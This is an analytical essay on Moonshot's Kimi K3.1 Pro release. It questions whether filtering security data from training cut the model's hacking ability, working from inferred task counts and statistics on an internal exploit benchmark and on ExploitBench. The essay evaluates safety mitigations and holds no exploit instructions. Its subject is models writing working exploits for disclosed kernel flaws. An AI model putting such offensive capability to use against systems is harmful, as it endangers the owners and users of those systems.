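The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual defences switched on. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%, so the released version failed twice as often (19.0% compared with 9.5%).

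Those percentages suggest that the test has 21 tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek. ITHome's Chinese news report on the release of the weights, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, adds a score for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All five scores are exactly what a test of that size would produce.

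| Model | Published score (%) | Tasks solved, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 | 19 |

A test with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same figures, but only if every model's count happened to be a multiple of two or three, respectively. Twenty-one is by far the most likely number of tasks, though it is inferred from the rounding and doesn't come from Moonshot.

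If it is right, the filter's whole measured effect is two tasks. Suppose the two versions differed only on those two. If the filter had done nothing, each difference would be equally likely to favour either version, so both would favour the same version half the time. The result is therefore hardly evidence that the filter weakened the model, let alone that it doubled the failures. The evidence for an improvement over K3 is stronger. If the released model gained ten tasks and lost none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 comparisons.

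It would be a mistake to conclude that the filter did nothing, since a test this small could also miss a substantial effect. Allowing three attempts also hides part of any reduction. If every task were equally hard and a model had a chance *p* of solving one in a single attempt, it would solve

1 − (1 − *p*)³

of them within three. Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% then correspond to single-attempt rates of about 54% and 42%, a somewhat wider gap. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative. Moonshot could settle the matter cheaply by running both versions on a few hundred tasks and publishing single-attempt scores.

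There are two reasons to expect a modest effect anyway. The cuts applied to mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model presumably kept what it had learned about security in pretraining. The programming tasks that Moonshot kept also train much of the skill needed to find flaws. If the scores are taken at face value, the new training would have added twelve tasks to K3's seven, and the filter reduced that gain by two.

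Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, similarly concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows gains in cyber capability but doesn't stop them while general programming keeps improving. There is good evidence that the gains continue, but the claim that filtering slows them rests on the two tasks.

Moonshot released the weights on November 5, a day after its deadline, which let outsiders check at least some of its claims. Colville reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found K3.1 Pro to be the strongest open model on its own cybersecurity tests, and that the model refused no questions on safety grounds. This confirms that the model is highly capable and that any weakness doesn't come from refusals. Moonshot's own ranking had put DeepSeek's model ahead, but by only one task. Artificial Analysis couldn't measure the filter's effect, because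 that requires the unfiltered version.

The released model's benchmark scores alone don't show how much the filter weakened its hacking ability. In the table that ITHome reproduces, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, between GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking, it scores 74.7%, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Removing hacking data could produce this pattern. But K3 was also far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, by 44 points, and Moonshot had announced no such removal for it. Moonshot's own comparison suggests that the filter accounts for only part of K3.1 Pro's remaining gap. The scores for rival models also mix Moonshot's runs with figures published elsewhere, as Maier notes, so differences of a few points mean little.

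K3.1 Pro also weakens the case that distillation caused K3's poor results. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%. Different people ran those tests, so the size of the rise is approximate, but Moonshot's internal test shows an equally large rise. If K3 had been weak mainly because its teacher's answers left out hacking, the remedy would seem to be more security data, but Moonshot removed security data. More programming practice was apparently enough. K3 may already have known much of what it needed but been unreliable at completing long attacks. That would fit its results on ExploitBench, where it earned partial credit but never ran its own code, and on Moonshot's internal test, where it ran its own code in a third of the tasks.

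That isn't a refutation, because some security material may have escaped Moonshot's filter, and the additional post-training could have used another model's outputs. Outsiders could now investigate K3's weakness directly, since the weights of both models are public. One test would be to train K3 briefly on ordinary programming tasks with no security content and see whether its ExploitBench score rises. The hardware is a serious obstacle, however. ITHome puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes in their usual format, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so even running the model takes a cluster of specialised machines, and training it takes considerably more.
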